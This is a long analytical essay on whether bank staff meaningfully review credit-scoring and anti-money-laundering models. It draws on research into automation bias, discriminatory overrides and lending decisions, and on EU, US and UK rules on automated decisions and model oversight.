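Banks have begun to use language models to explain scores in writing. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system at their employer, the Singaporean bank OCBC. It looks for *money mules*, customers whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A conventional model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. A language model then briefly describes the ten facts that contributed most to each high score.

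In a month of live use, three full-time analysts confirmed 89% of alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules more than doubled, from about 129 to 269. The analysts said the written accounts took less effort than the charts they had used before, and drew their attention to warning signs they didn't normally monitor.

The new scoring model probably produced most of the improvement, but the figures can't confirm this because they compare the old rules only with the complete system of scores and written accounts. The analysts who confirmed the alerts had also read the accounts, so automation bias could be mistaken for better detection. If 240 of the 302 customers were mules, and persuasive accounts led analysts to confirm 29 innocent customers as well, the bank would still record 269 confirmed mules and a success rate of 89%.

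Zhang and colleagues had evaluators rate three language models' explanations of 20 alerts for factual accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model that OCBC chose scored 4.2, and the others scored 3.65 and 2.55. The explanations sometimes exaggerated a fact's contribution tenfold or misinterpreted the ratio of money coming in to money going out. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed money mules, so the test can't show how convincing the explanations would be if the customer were innocent.

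Other researchers are building systems to automate investigations. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes one that searches the web for bad news about a customer and calculates a risk score. It could distinguish people on sanctions lists, watchlists and lists of political figures from a set of clean names drawn from academic sources. A bank's queue is harder to screen because most customers are obscure and very few are criminals. *AMLBench* (2026) tests a more demanding task, in which an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra traces funds through 24 real blockchain cases, with up to 50 rounds of queries and decisions for each. The largest case has about 2.62 million transfer records.

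These tests measure what the software can do, but not whether an analyst would notice when it was wrong. No published trial appears to have randomly varied whether bank analysts see a language model's explanation of an alert and then checked their decisions against known answers. The confidentiality of bank data is part of the reason; *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) notes that it makes results hard to reproduce or compare.

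A bank could run such a trial internally by withholding the written explanation from a random half of its alerts and mixing in old cases with known outcomes, at roughly the rate such cases occur in real work. Some of the old cases should involve innocent customers with high scores, to test whether a fluent list of warning signs leads analysts to report them.

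## Biased recommendations: whether staff correct them

A biased model repeatedly makes errors against the same group of customers. EU law relies partly on human oversight to prevent this, but staff can correct such a model only if they notice the bias and don't share it. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether staff correct biased recommendations. In the summer of 2023, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and 706 from personnel departments.

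### Choosing whom to trust

The bankers played a *trust game*, in which one person lends money to another who is free to keep it. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to imagine borrowing 100 points, worth €4.30, and investing them to make 300. They could return any amount from 0 to 300 points, and on average chose to return 108. The bankers then decided which of these people to lend to, and each banker received the amount that one of their chosen borrowers had returned. Personnel staff instead hired people from the same group to add up numbers, and earned more when the person they hired got more sums right.

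All 528 applicants had committed to a repayment in advance, so the researchers, unlike most lenders, knew what the rejected ones would have returned.

The researchers trained random forests on the applicants' answers. The "generic" model for each task used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an "interview score" from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality, but it could still have favoured one group indirectly, for instance if men and women had different incomes.

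Roughly a third of the staff had no model, a third had the fair one and a third the generic one. Each person made 12 choices between two applicants, who usually differed in gender or nationality. Staff with a model saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic, from two minuses to two pluses. The generic model might give a man two pluses for his gender and a woman two minuses for hers. The researchers also told staff that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate, so its bias was easier to see than it would be at most real lenders.

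### Whether staff corrected the model

Staff followed the two models equally often, but neither very closely. When a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, staff chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The grades still had some influence after the researchers controlled for the applicants' characteristics.

The bankers' results show how little they gained from it.

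| Bankers had | Average repayment from applicants they chose (points) | Average repayment if they had followed the model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 109.1 | – |
| Fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Bankers did about as well as chance without a model, and neither model helped them. The models' own results may be inflated because the researchers kept no separate test set, and the bankers chose among the same people whose answers had trained the models. The generic model also had more facts to memorize individuals by, so the table may exaggerate how much accuracy the fair model lost by ignoring gender and nationality.

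Without a model, the staff as a whole favoured women and Germans. The fair model helped men by removing the gender bias, but German staff who used it remained biased against Italians. The generic model increased the bias against Italians. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the generic model also turned the bias against men into one against women. The full report describes this reversal among male staff and a weaker effect among female staff.

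These results combine the two professions. Bankers without a model showed no bias by gender or nationality, so the fair model may have had little to correct in banking. The researchers did not measure the models' effects on bias separately for bankers. Bankers said they relied on the models less than personnel staff did, and rated them as less fair and less accurate.

Staff rated the generic model just as fair as the fair one, despite the warning. Those who said they had relied on a model were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they hadn't. A bank therefore couldn't learn much about overrides by asking its staff.

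### Personal preferences

Before making any choices, staff said which characteristics mattered to them. Only 17% called gender irrelevant. Staff who said they preferred women or Italians chose more of them. This link was about as strong with either model as with no model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that staff overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences.

They also tested an argument by the economist Khan that accurate, unbiased advice could make a biased person discriminate *more*. Suppose a banker lends to a man unless a woman is likely to return at least 20 points more. One woman would return 120 points and one man 110. With an accurate model, the banker knows the difference is only 10 points and always chooses the man. Without one, the banker will sometimes guess that the difference is at least 20 points and choose the woman.

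The experiment found no sign of this effect. But it was a weak test because staff made little use of the models, and advice can't increase discrimination by people who mostly disregard it.

The conference paper adds that staff followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. The full report gives inconsistent evidence on nationality. In one passage, the model's bias toward Germans influences Italian staff more, and in another it influences German staff more.

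### Diluting a bias without correcting it

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is a fair reading if the comparison is with staff who had no model, but the staff probably reduced discrimination a great deal compared with letting the generic model decide alone.

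Suppose the generic model recommends the man in 90 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman, and staff follow it 55% of the time. They will choose the man in about 50 of those 90 pairs and in about 4 of the other 10, or 54 in all. This almost eliminates the bias, but only because the staff's choices depend so little on the model's recommendations. Choosing at random would remove the remaining bias, but it would also discard any information the model provides about repayment.

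To correct the bias, staff would have had to override the model mainly when gender or nationality had decided the overall grade. The screen showed separate grades for gender and nationality, so staff could have identified these cases. Someone who discounted those two grades and kept the others would have followed the generic model less often than the fair one, but on average staff did not follow it less often.

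### How far a trust game represents lending

Borrowers in the game always had the money to repay, so the bankers had to judge how honest or generous a stranger would be. Real borrowers often default because they have lost a job or a customer. The game also had no credit history, contract or penalty for keeping the money. A banker's experience with payslips and accounts would have helped little, which may explain why the bankers did no better than chance. Loan officers who know more about the decision might be better at spotting a bad recommendation, or more likely to resist a good one.

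The bankers had to lend to one applicant in each pair, so they never had to apply a cut-off. The researchers also left out pairs whose overall grades differed by more than two steps, clearer cases in which staff might have agreed with the model more often. The bankers earned only about €4.40 each from their choices and had no manager or supervisor to question them.

I would therefore not use the 55% figure to predict how often loan officers follow a scorecard. The experiment is better evidence that showing people a model's bias and warning them about it may not change how they treat its advice.

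### The company's interest

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards. Most saw their job as representing their employer, and put its interests before their own view of fairness. One German finance professional said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some interviewees would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether decisions made with AI had turned out well. They were volunteers and may not be typical, but their answers suggest that a bank can't rely on its employees' consciences to correct bias. It could give employees a specific rule, such as referring any case in which a protected characteristic has changed the recommendation, though a bank that can write such a rule could also remove the characteristic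 from the model.

Many interviewees believed they were better than AI at seeing how an applicant's characteristics interact. Gaudeul and colleagues suspect the opposite, and the Chinese loan officers in Liu's study did mostly add up a few familiar facts. The experiment's screen may have encouraged the belief by showing a column of pluses and minuses, which makes a random forest look as if it just adds factors up.

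### Mortgage overrides and race

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied nearly 9 million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Their data included both an automated recommendation and the lender's decision for each one. The automated systems belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, and to the Federal Housing Administration, which insures them. The systems are not allowed to use an applicant's race or neighbourhood. An underwriter at the lender, not the loan officer, makes the final decision.

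Lenders denied about 7% of the applications that the systems recommended accepting, and approved about 40% of those the systems recommended rejecting. The table shows how this affected each group. Its middle rows are calculated from rounded published rates of denial and disagreement, so they could be off by most of a percentage point.

| Per 100 applicants | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
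| Rejected by the automated system | 5 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Low-side overrides (lender approved anyway) | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| High-side overrides (lender denied anyway) | 5.5 | 9.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Denied by the lender | 8 | 18 | 11 | 10 |

The gap in rejection rates between Black and White applicants was 8.5 percentage points in the automated recommendations and 9.1 in the lenders' decisions. If lenders had followed every recommendation, the gap would have been only slightly smaller. Lenders narrowed it when they approved applicants the systems had rejected (low-side overrides), because the systems had rejected a larger share of Black applicants, leaving more of those decisions to reverse. They widened it by slightly more when they rejected applicants the systems had approved (high-side overrides).

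Bhutta and colleagues tested whether lenders treated similar applicants alike, which these totals don't show. They compared applicants who received the same recommendation, then narrowed the comparison to those with similar finances.

| Extra denials compared with White applicants (percentage points) | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
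| Also similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans, in the same county and at the same lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Part of the drop from 4.3 to 2.0 points comes from *overlays*, a lender's own requirements on top of the automated system's, such as a higher minimum credit score. Such a rule rejects more Black applicants even if staff apply it equally, because their average score was 685, compared with 726 for White applicants. The lender's management is responsible for that part of the gap, and retraining underwriters would not remove it.

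The remaining 2 points involve overrides in both directions. When the system recommended acceptance, lenders were 1.8 points more likely to deny a Black applicant than a similar White one. When it recommended rejection, they were 3.0 points less likely to approve the Black applicant anyway. The system recommended accepting far more applicants than it recommended rejecting, so denials of applicants it recommended accepting account for roughly three-quarters of the 2 points. Lenders can't check these denials against repayment records.

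### How much of the remaining gap is bias

Bhutta and colleagues argue that even 2 points overstates the role of discrimination, because lenders know things that the data leave out. The automated systems were 1.5 points more likely to reject Black applicants than White applicants with the same recorded finances. The systems don't use race, so they must have been responding to something else, such as smaller cash reserves. Lenders may have given the same facts more weight than the systems did. This explanation works less well for Hispanic and Asian applicants, for whom the systems showed almost no gap.

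Bhutta and colleagues also compared the 100 largest lenders. Lenders that were stricter with White applicants had larger unexplained gaps for minorities, and the least strict had almost none. Among lenders of government-backed loans, the stricter ones had fewer borrowers fall seriously behind within a year. They infer that strict lenders set higher standards on facts missing from the data, and that minority applicants met those standards less often.

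Bias could produce the same pattern. Suppose every lender is 25% more likely to deny a Black applicant than a similar White one. A lender that denies 4% of White applicants would have a gap of 1 percentage point, and one that denies 12% would have a gap of 3. Stricter lenders would have larger gaps even if no facts were missing, and their strictness could still make their loans perform better.

Less personal contact did not seem to narrow the unexplained gap for Black applicants. The gap was about 2 points larger at "fintech" lenders, which automate more of the process, than at other lenders. By contrast, NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* describes earlier research that found in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues point out that this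 research did not control for credit scores.

Some unequal treatment may happen before anyone decides on the loan. Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Staff could contribute to these gaps by giving some applicants less help. In a survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays. A denial for missing documents would look justified in the file even if the lender's poor service had caused the gap.

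The version Bhutta and colleagues published in 2025 keeps the estimate of the unexplained gap at 1 to 2 points. That is still much smaller than the roughly 8 points that a well-known study found for Black and Hispanic applicants in the early 1990s.

### Preference and mistaken belief

The remedy for staff bias depends partly on its source. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, distinguish *preference-based bias*, which comes from liking or disliking a group regardless of its members' credit risk, from *belief-based bias*, which comes from an evaluator's possibly mistaken beliefs about that risk.

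The two are hard to tell apart in a single decision, so the researchers followed people who borrowed repeatedly from an Asian microlender. An earlier version of the paper, *Uncovering the Source of Evaluation Bias in Micro-Lending* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), describes 311,200 applications from 2015 to 2017. The evaluators had no AI tools, and the lender assigned applications to them at random.

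Suppose a man and a woman each have a 10% chance of defaulting, but an evaluator believes the chance is 12% for men and 8% for women. The evaluator will favour the woman at first. After both have repaid several loans, their records matter more than the evaluator's assumptions about their gender, and the two estimates move closer together. If the evaluator still favours the woman, the researchers' statistical model attributes the difference to preference.

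The evaluators favoured women because of both their beliefs and their preferences. The bias from beliefs faded as they saw how borrowers repaid, but the bias from preferences persisted. Evaluators learned about individual borrowers, not necessarily about men and women in general, so even one with years of experience could misjudge a new applicant. About 62% of borrowers applied only once, so the lender could not correct mistaken beliefs about them this way.

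The method could also misclassify other reasons for a decision as preference. For instance, if women were easier to contact when a payment was late, an evaluator might sensibly keep favouring them, and the model could count this as bias unless the data captured that difference.

The researchers had unusually good evidence on wrong rejections because the lender had approved every applicant for a time. The FDIC considers this remedy prohibitively expensive, but the lender's average loan was only about $450. The two versions of the study differ on why the lender would have made more profit without the bias. In the 2021 version, the simulated gain came from approving fewer people who would default, especially women. In the 2026 version, it came from approving more men who would repay.

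Machine-learning models trained on the evaluators' decisions inherited the evaluators' bias in a weaker form. If a bank builds a model this way and asks the same staff to check it, they may see nothing wrong because they share its bias. Hu and colleagues suggest using models to assess repeat borrowers and human evaluators to assess new ones, once the lender has reduced the evaluators' bias. This condition matters because evaluators have no repayment record to correct their beliefs about a new applicant.

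## Who answers for the decision: law and bank supervision

How closely staff follow a model can affect whether a loan refusal is lawful. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so lenders have a legal reason to involve an employee in the decision. Courts and supervisors have had to work out how much that employee must do.

### The Schufa ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, a law authorizes it, or the customer explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer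 put their case, contest the decision and ask for an employee to intervene.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide how far this protection reaches. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau Schufa. She asked Schufa to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. Schufa told her her credit score and outlined its method, but refused to list the facts it had used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

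If Schufa had been right that it made no automated decision, it would have owed customers no explanation of one, and the lender generally couldn't have explained a score that another company had calculated. The CJEU gave this gap as one reason for ruling against Schufa. It held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which the lender "draws strongly".

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the processing is wholly automated, and the effect on the person is serious. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that Schufa's calculation was automated. On the seriousness of the effect, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's application in almost all cases. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score therefore counted as a decision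 because of a factual finding about lenders. The CJEU did not set a percentage to define "strongly".

The data protection lawyer Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the credit bureau as well as the lender. In a 2025 case about the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU also limited the trade-secret defence. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. If it thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides what the person may see.

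### What deference does to the bank's position

Suppose two banks buy the same score from a credit bureau. Staff at the first bank refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a poor score, and staff at the second refuse 60. The score practically determines the outcome at the first bank but probably not at the second. The bureau would need one of the Article 22 exceptions for the scores it sends to the first bank, even though it makes the same calculation for both and controls neither bank's staff.

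Both patterns occur in practice, at least outside this legal setting. In Bhutta and colleagues' study, US mortgage lenders approved about 40% of the applications that automated systems recommended rejecting. The European bank that Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied allowed no approvals below its cut-off.

The CJEU classified the calculation of the score as an automated decision, and only assumed for the sake of argument that the bank's refusal might be one too. Züger and colleagues read the case more broadly and say that a process still counts as automated if an employee simply accepts the system's recommendation. European data protection authorities take a similar view in their guidelines on automated decisions. They advise that a decision with only token human review still falls under Article 22, and that a real reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But the CJEU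 did not rule on a loan officer's decision, and its argument about the gap in protection fits less well when a bank calculates the score itself, because the bank can then explain it.

If a court extended the ruling to a bank whose staff always defer, the bank could probably go on lending as before under the contract or consent exception, but it would have to offer refused customers an explanation and a genuine review on request. It would have to stop lending this way only if no exception applied.

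The rate at which staff agree with a score is a poor measure of how carefully they review it. Suppose only 3 of every 100 applicants below a model's cut-off are worth lending to. A perfect reviewer would refuse the other 97, and an employee who never opened a file would refuse all 100. That difference matters to a supervisor who wants to know whether review works, but it doesn't affect the question the CJEU answered, since the score weighs heavily on the applicant in both cases. A bank could also lower its agreement rate without improving its review, by approving a few rejected applicants at random.

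### The AI Act and the new right to a review

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Under Article 26, the firm using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

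The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but expressly exempts those that detect financial fraud. A bank therefore has no duty under Article 14 to make its fraud model easy for analysts to oversee, although a blocked payment can also harm a customer. The credit category covers only natural persons, so it would not include the company ratings that Harding and Vasconcelos studied. Some consumer lenders may also fall outside the category, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which is how Züger and colleagues' interviewees described their banks' traffic-light systems. The credit bureau score that those systems use could still be covered.

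The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for credit scoring, because the technical standards were not ready. Whether Article 14 is binding on a lender yet depends on the amended text. On either timetable, the duties are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on staff.

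Consumers have a more direct right under the new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026. Article 18 lets a consumer ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment, express a view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. In practice, the right depends on each country having passed the directive into national law.

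This right applies whenever the lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a bank can't avoid it by showing that its staff often overrule the model. Article 22 of the GDPR is harder to trigger because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The directive does not cover mortgages, and most of the loans it does cover are for up to €100,000.

Only customers who ask will get a review. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and 5% of both the rightly and the wrongly refused ask for a review. Reviewers then see five of the 100 mistakes, and if they catch 40% of those, they correct two. The real result could be better, because the customers who ask are not a random sample. An applicant who had nowhere on the form to enter severance pay, for example, knows the bank missed it and can tell the reviewer. The reviewer then has information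 that the model lacked and that rereading the file would not reveal.

### Overrides in European capital rules

Bank capital rules contain the most specific requirements on overrides. A bank permitted to use its own models to calculate how much capital it needs must sort its borrowers into risk grades. Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires the bank to document when staff may override a grade and who may approve this. The bank must also record each override and the name of the person responsible, and analyse how the overridden loans perform, separately for each person. The European Banking Authority's 2017 guidelines on estimating default risk add that a bank should set a maximum acceptable rate of overrides for each model.

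Under these rules, an override is a change to the grade. An officer who accepts a poor grade and lends anyway has overridden the model in the sense used so far, but not under these rules. The analysis would therefore omit many of the low-side overrides that decide whether a consumer gets a loan.

The person-by-person analysis is a good idea, but banks will often have too little data for it. At the US bank Harding and Vasconcelos studied, which these rules don't cover, 328 managers changed 16,923 ratings over nine years, or about 52 each. The bank recorded 359 defaults across 37,449 ratings, slightly under 1%. If overridden ratings had the same default rate, the average manager would have had about half a default among their overrides, too few to tell a good manager from a bad one. Consumer lenders would have more data, since their officers decide more cases and more of their borrowers default.

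Article 172 also places a greater burden on managers who override a grade than on those who defer to it. A manager who overrides has to justify the change and put a name to it, and may later hear that the loan failed. Deferring leaves no such record, even if the grade was obviously wrong. This could encourage staff to leave grades alone. Article 174 works against this by requiring banks to have people review the model's grades, look for errors and take account of information the model lacks. I know of no study that has measured which effect is stronger.

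### What US supervisors expect

US supervisors now give less detailed advice on credit scoring than before. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin published on April 17, rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models and its 2011 general guidance on models. The OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve issued the replacement together.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks should build, test, monitor and document their models. It does not discuss staff overrides or set an acceptable rate for them. Its most relevant passage notes that when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, comparing the model's results with real outcomes helps to evaluate that judgment. The same comparison would work for overrides, but the guidance does not suggest it.

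The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can act, however, if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, but the agencies plan to ask for information about them. Its definition of a model also excludes fixed rules not based on statistical theory, so a traffic-light system like the German ones might not count as a model.

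Some older expectations still apply. The bulletin's list of rescinded documents does not include the OCC's *Credit Card Lending* handbook, which contains a sample report on overrides. The federal agencies' 2009 fair-lending examination procedures treat a lack of clear guidance on credit-score overrides as a risk factor for discrimination. An examiner who finds that staff approved some applicants below the cut-off score will want to know whether they did the same for similar applicants of another race.

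Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules, a lender that refuses an application must be ready to give the applicant the specific reasons, and a low score isn't enough. If an employee rejects someone who passed the score, the reasons must come from the employee's own assessment. This produces a written record of high-side overrides, which lenders can never check against repayment data. The stated reason may still be an excuse. Lenders often cited incomplete paperwork for the denials that Bhutta and colleagues could not otherwise explain.

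A limit on override rates would not do the same work as these records, because a rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right.

### Senior managers in Britain

British regulators can hold individual executives responsible under the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that person's area, regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also expects banks that use internal models for their capital requirements to make a senior manager responsible for model risk.

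This puts responsibility closer to the decisions that make review good or bad. A loan officer with 200 files to check in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and has little control over a workload set by a manager. The regime doesn't define "reasonable steps" for a model. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, to publish guidance by the end of the year. The guidance would cover the assurance the regulator expects from senior managers over AI that could harm consumers.

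Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarizes the replies from the Treasury and the regulators to the Treasury Select Committee. The committee had mainly asked whether the regulators were doing enough about the risks. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see".

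Britain has also rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether it does must consider how far profiling produced the decision. A British court could therefore apply this test directly to a loan officer who always follows the score, which the CJEU did not do.

### Real and nominal review at German lenders

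Züger and colleagues' interviews suggest part of what "meaningful" would require in a bank. One requirement is authority, and the risk analysts who receive yellow-light cases have it. A credit-risk expert told the researchers that "people make the decisions" and that an analyst may have reasons to approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating.

That description fits the yellow lights better than the red ones. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, and 600 get a green light, 250 a red light and 150 a yellow light. Front-office staff approve all the greens and reverse three of the reds, while analysts approve half the yellows. The bank can truthfully report that an employee decided every case and that specialists judged 150 of them independently. Yet 247 of the 250 applicants with a red light got the outcome the system recommended. A supervisor should ask for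 the figures by colour, because under the same policy review can be real for one colour and nominal for another.

Reviewers also need information that the system lacks. Some interviewees complained that online application forms had no free-text field, so customers could not describe anything the form did not ask about. In a branch, an adviser can help the customer enter the data correctly or start a manual process, but an online customer has to do this alone. If the bank then gives a reviewer the same incomplete form, the reviewer has the authority to overrule the system but no extra information on which to base that decision.

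Staff did not always know what kind of system they were using. Advisers who used it every day called it AI, while managers said it followed fairly simple rules and did not use machine learning. An adviser may be slower to challenge a recommendation if they think a learning system found a hidden pattern in the application than if they know a manager wrote a rule with no entry for severance pay. The researchers list this confusion as a possible influence on decisions, but they did not measure its effect.

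Züger and colleagues warn against giving people legal responsibility for decisions they have no real means of changing. They cite the argument that companies can use such a person to escape the restrictions on automated decisions, even if the person only approves what the system proposes. As a check on this, internal audit departments, outside auditors, the national regulator BaFin and the European Central Bank all audit lending at German banks, and internal audits look at staffing levels as well as compliance with the rules.

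The study has no figures on how often staff overrode a green or red light, so it can't show how much of the review was real. Interviewees also had reason to stress the role of human judgment, since some of them did that work and the law treats decisions that involve it more favorably. Their accounts are more useful as a list of conditions for a bank to check than as evidence that German lenders meet them.

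### Officials' doubts about human review

In 2026 people close to bank supervision began to publicly question human review. In February, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that firms had told the Bank of England that established controls were under strain as generative AI and AI agents moved into core processes. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had suggested it was more important to retain overall accountability.

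A bank can be accountable for decisions that no employee reviewed. Card issuers already answer for payments that fixed rules decline within milliseconds. One reason not to review every decision is volume. If a model makes 100,000 decisions a day, spending two minutes on each takes about 3,300 hours, or more than 400 full-time staff. Spending 20 minutes on one in a hundred takes a tenth of that time and will probably reveal more about the model's faults, but it does not help customers whose files are not in the sample.

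Wrongly rejected customers are the best argument for keeping case-by-case review in lending, because accountability works mainly after somebody has noticed harm, and wrong rejections seldom come to light. There is also good evidence that some reviewers help, and the strongest is Berg's finding that independent risk managers cut mortgage defaults. Officials' general doubts about human review may be justified for a clerk who has two minutes per case, but not for a specialist who has authority and no sales target.

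Review can also serve purposes besides accuracy. Züger and colleagues draw on a list of nine roles by the legal scholar Crootof and co-authors, which includes correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity, slowing a process down and helping customers deal with the system. Züger and colleagues add handling special cases that the system was not built for. They also cite research in which people initially trusted a decision more if a human was involved. I would count that trust as a benefit only if the review is real, since otherwise the bank hasn't earned it.

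A June 2026 consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, describes several kinds of oversight, from human approval of every decision to a "kill switch" that stops the system. It leaves each firm to choose among them according to the risk. The FSB considers any of them meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It says firms should reward staff for the quality of their reviews, track overrides and look for patterns in them.

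The FSB report helpfully covers incentives. The field studies found that pay had large effects, while European data protection guidelines concentrate on authority and competence. The report also suggests more human oversight as one way to compensate when a firm can't explain a model well. This is harder to defend, because well-informed microloan evaluators gained more from working with an algorithm when they could see its reasons. More oversight may help if reviewers have their own information or compare results with outcomes, but it probably won't if they only look harder at the same score.

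The FSB's final report, published in October, called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when AI agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The recommendations do not bind banks unless national authorities adopt them.

### Whether the rules change what staff do

Most of these rules regulate how banks set up reviews, so a bank could comply with several of them without its staff catching any more mistakes.

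| Rule | What it requires | How a bank could comply without better decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decision with serious effects, unless an exception applies | Use the contract exception and offer a review that repeats the score |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can understand, override and stop | Train staff and give them an override button that nobody uses |
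| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Explanation and review on request | Have a second employee confirm the first decision |
| EU capital rules, Article 172 | Records of overrides and analysis of how the loans perform | Discourage overrides, so that there is little to analyse |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Reasonable steps by a named executive | Write a review policy without checking whether it works |

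A court or supervisor might well reject some of these arrangements, particularly a sham review, but would first have to find out about them. The bank's paperwork would look much the same whether the review was real or a sham.

No published study appears to have measured whether loan officers changed their decisions because of the Schufa ruling, the AI Act, the EU's override records or the British regime. Researchers could start with the ruling by comparing banks whose staff had almost always followed the bureau score with banks whose staff often overrode it, before and after December 2023. The first group had more reason to change, so the comparison might show an effect. If overrides rose, researchers would also need to know how the extra loans performed.

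The nearest evidence comes from experiments on responsibility. Telling microloan evaluators that they had primary authority made them feel more responsible, but the researchers reported no improvement in their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had participants do a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Participants who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors than those who had to answer for other things, such as speed. This suggests that the effect depends on what a person is responsible for, so an officer who must account only for reviewing each file on time may defer as much as before. However, a simulated flight task differs greatly from approving loans, and an executive's legal liability may not affect the officer at all.

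Warnings have been less effective. Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies partly on overseers being aware of automation bias, but when European Commission researchers warned bankers and personnel staff about a biased model, the participants followed its recommendations as often as those of a fair model.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that requiring it can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green therefore proposed a stricter approach, in which a government agency must show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm. Green wrote about public bodies, but the argument applies equally to a bank that cites human review as its safeguard.

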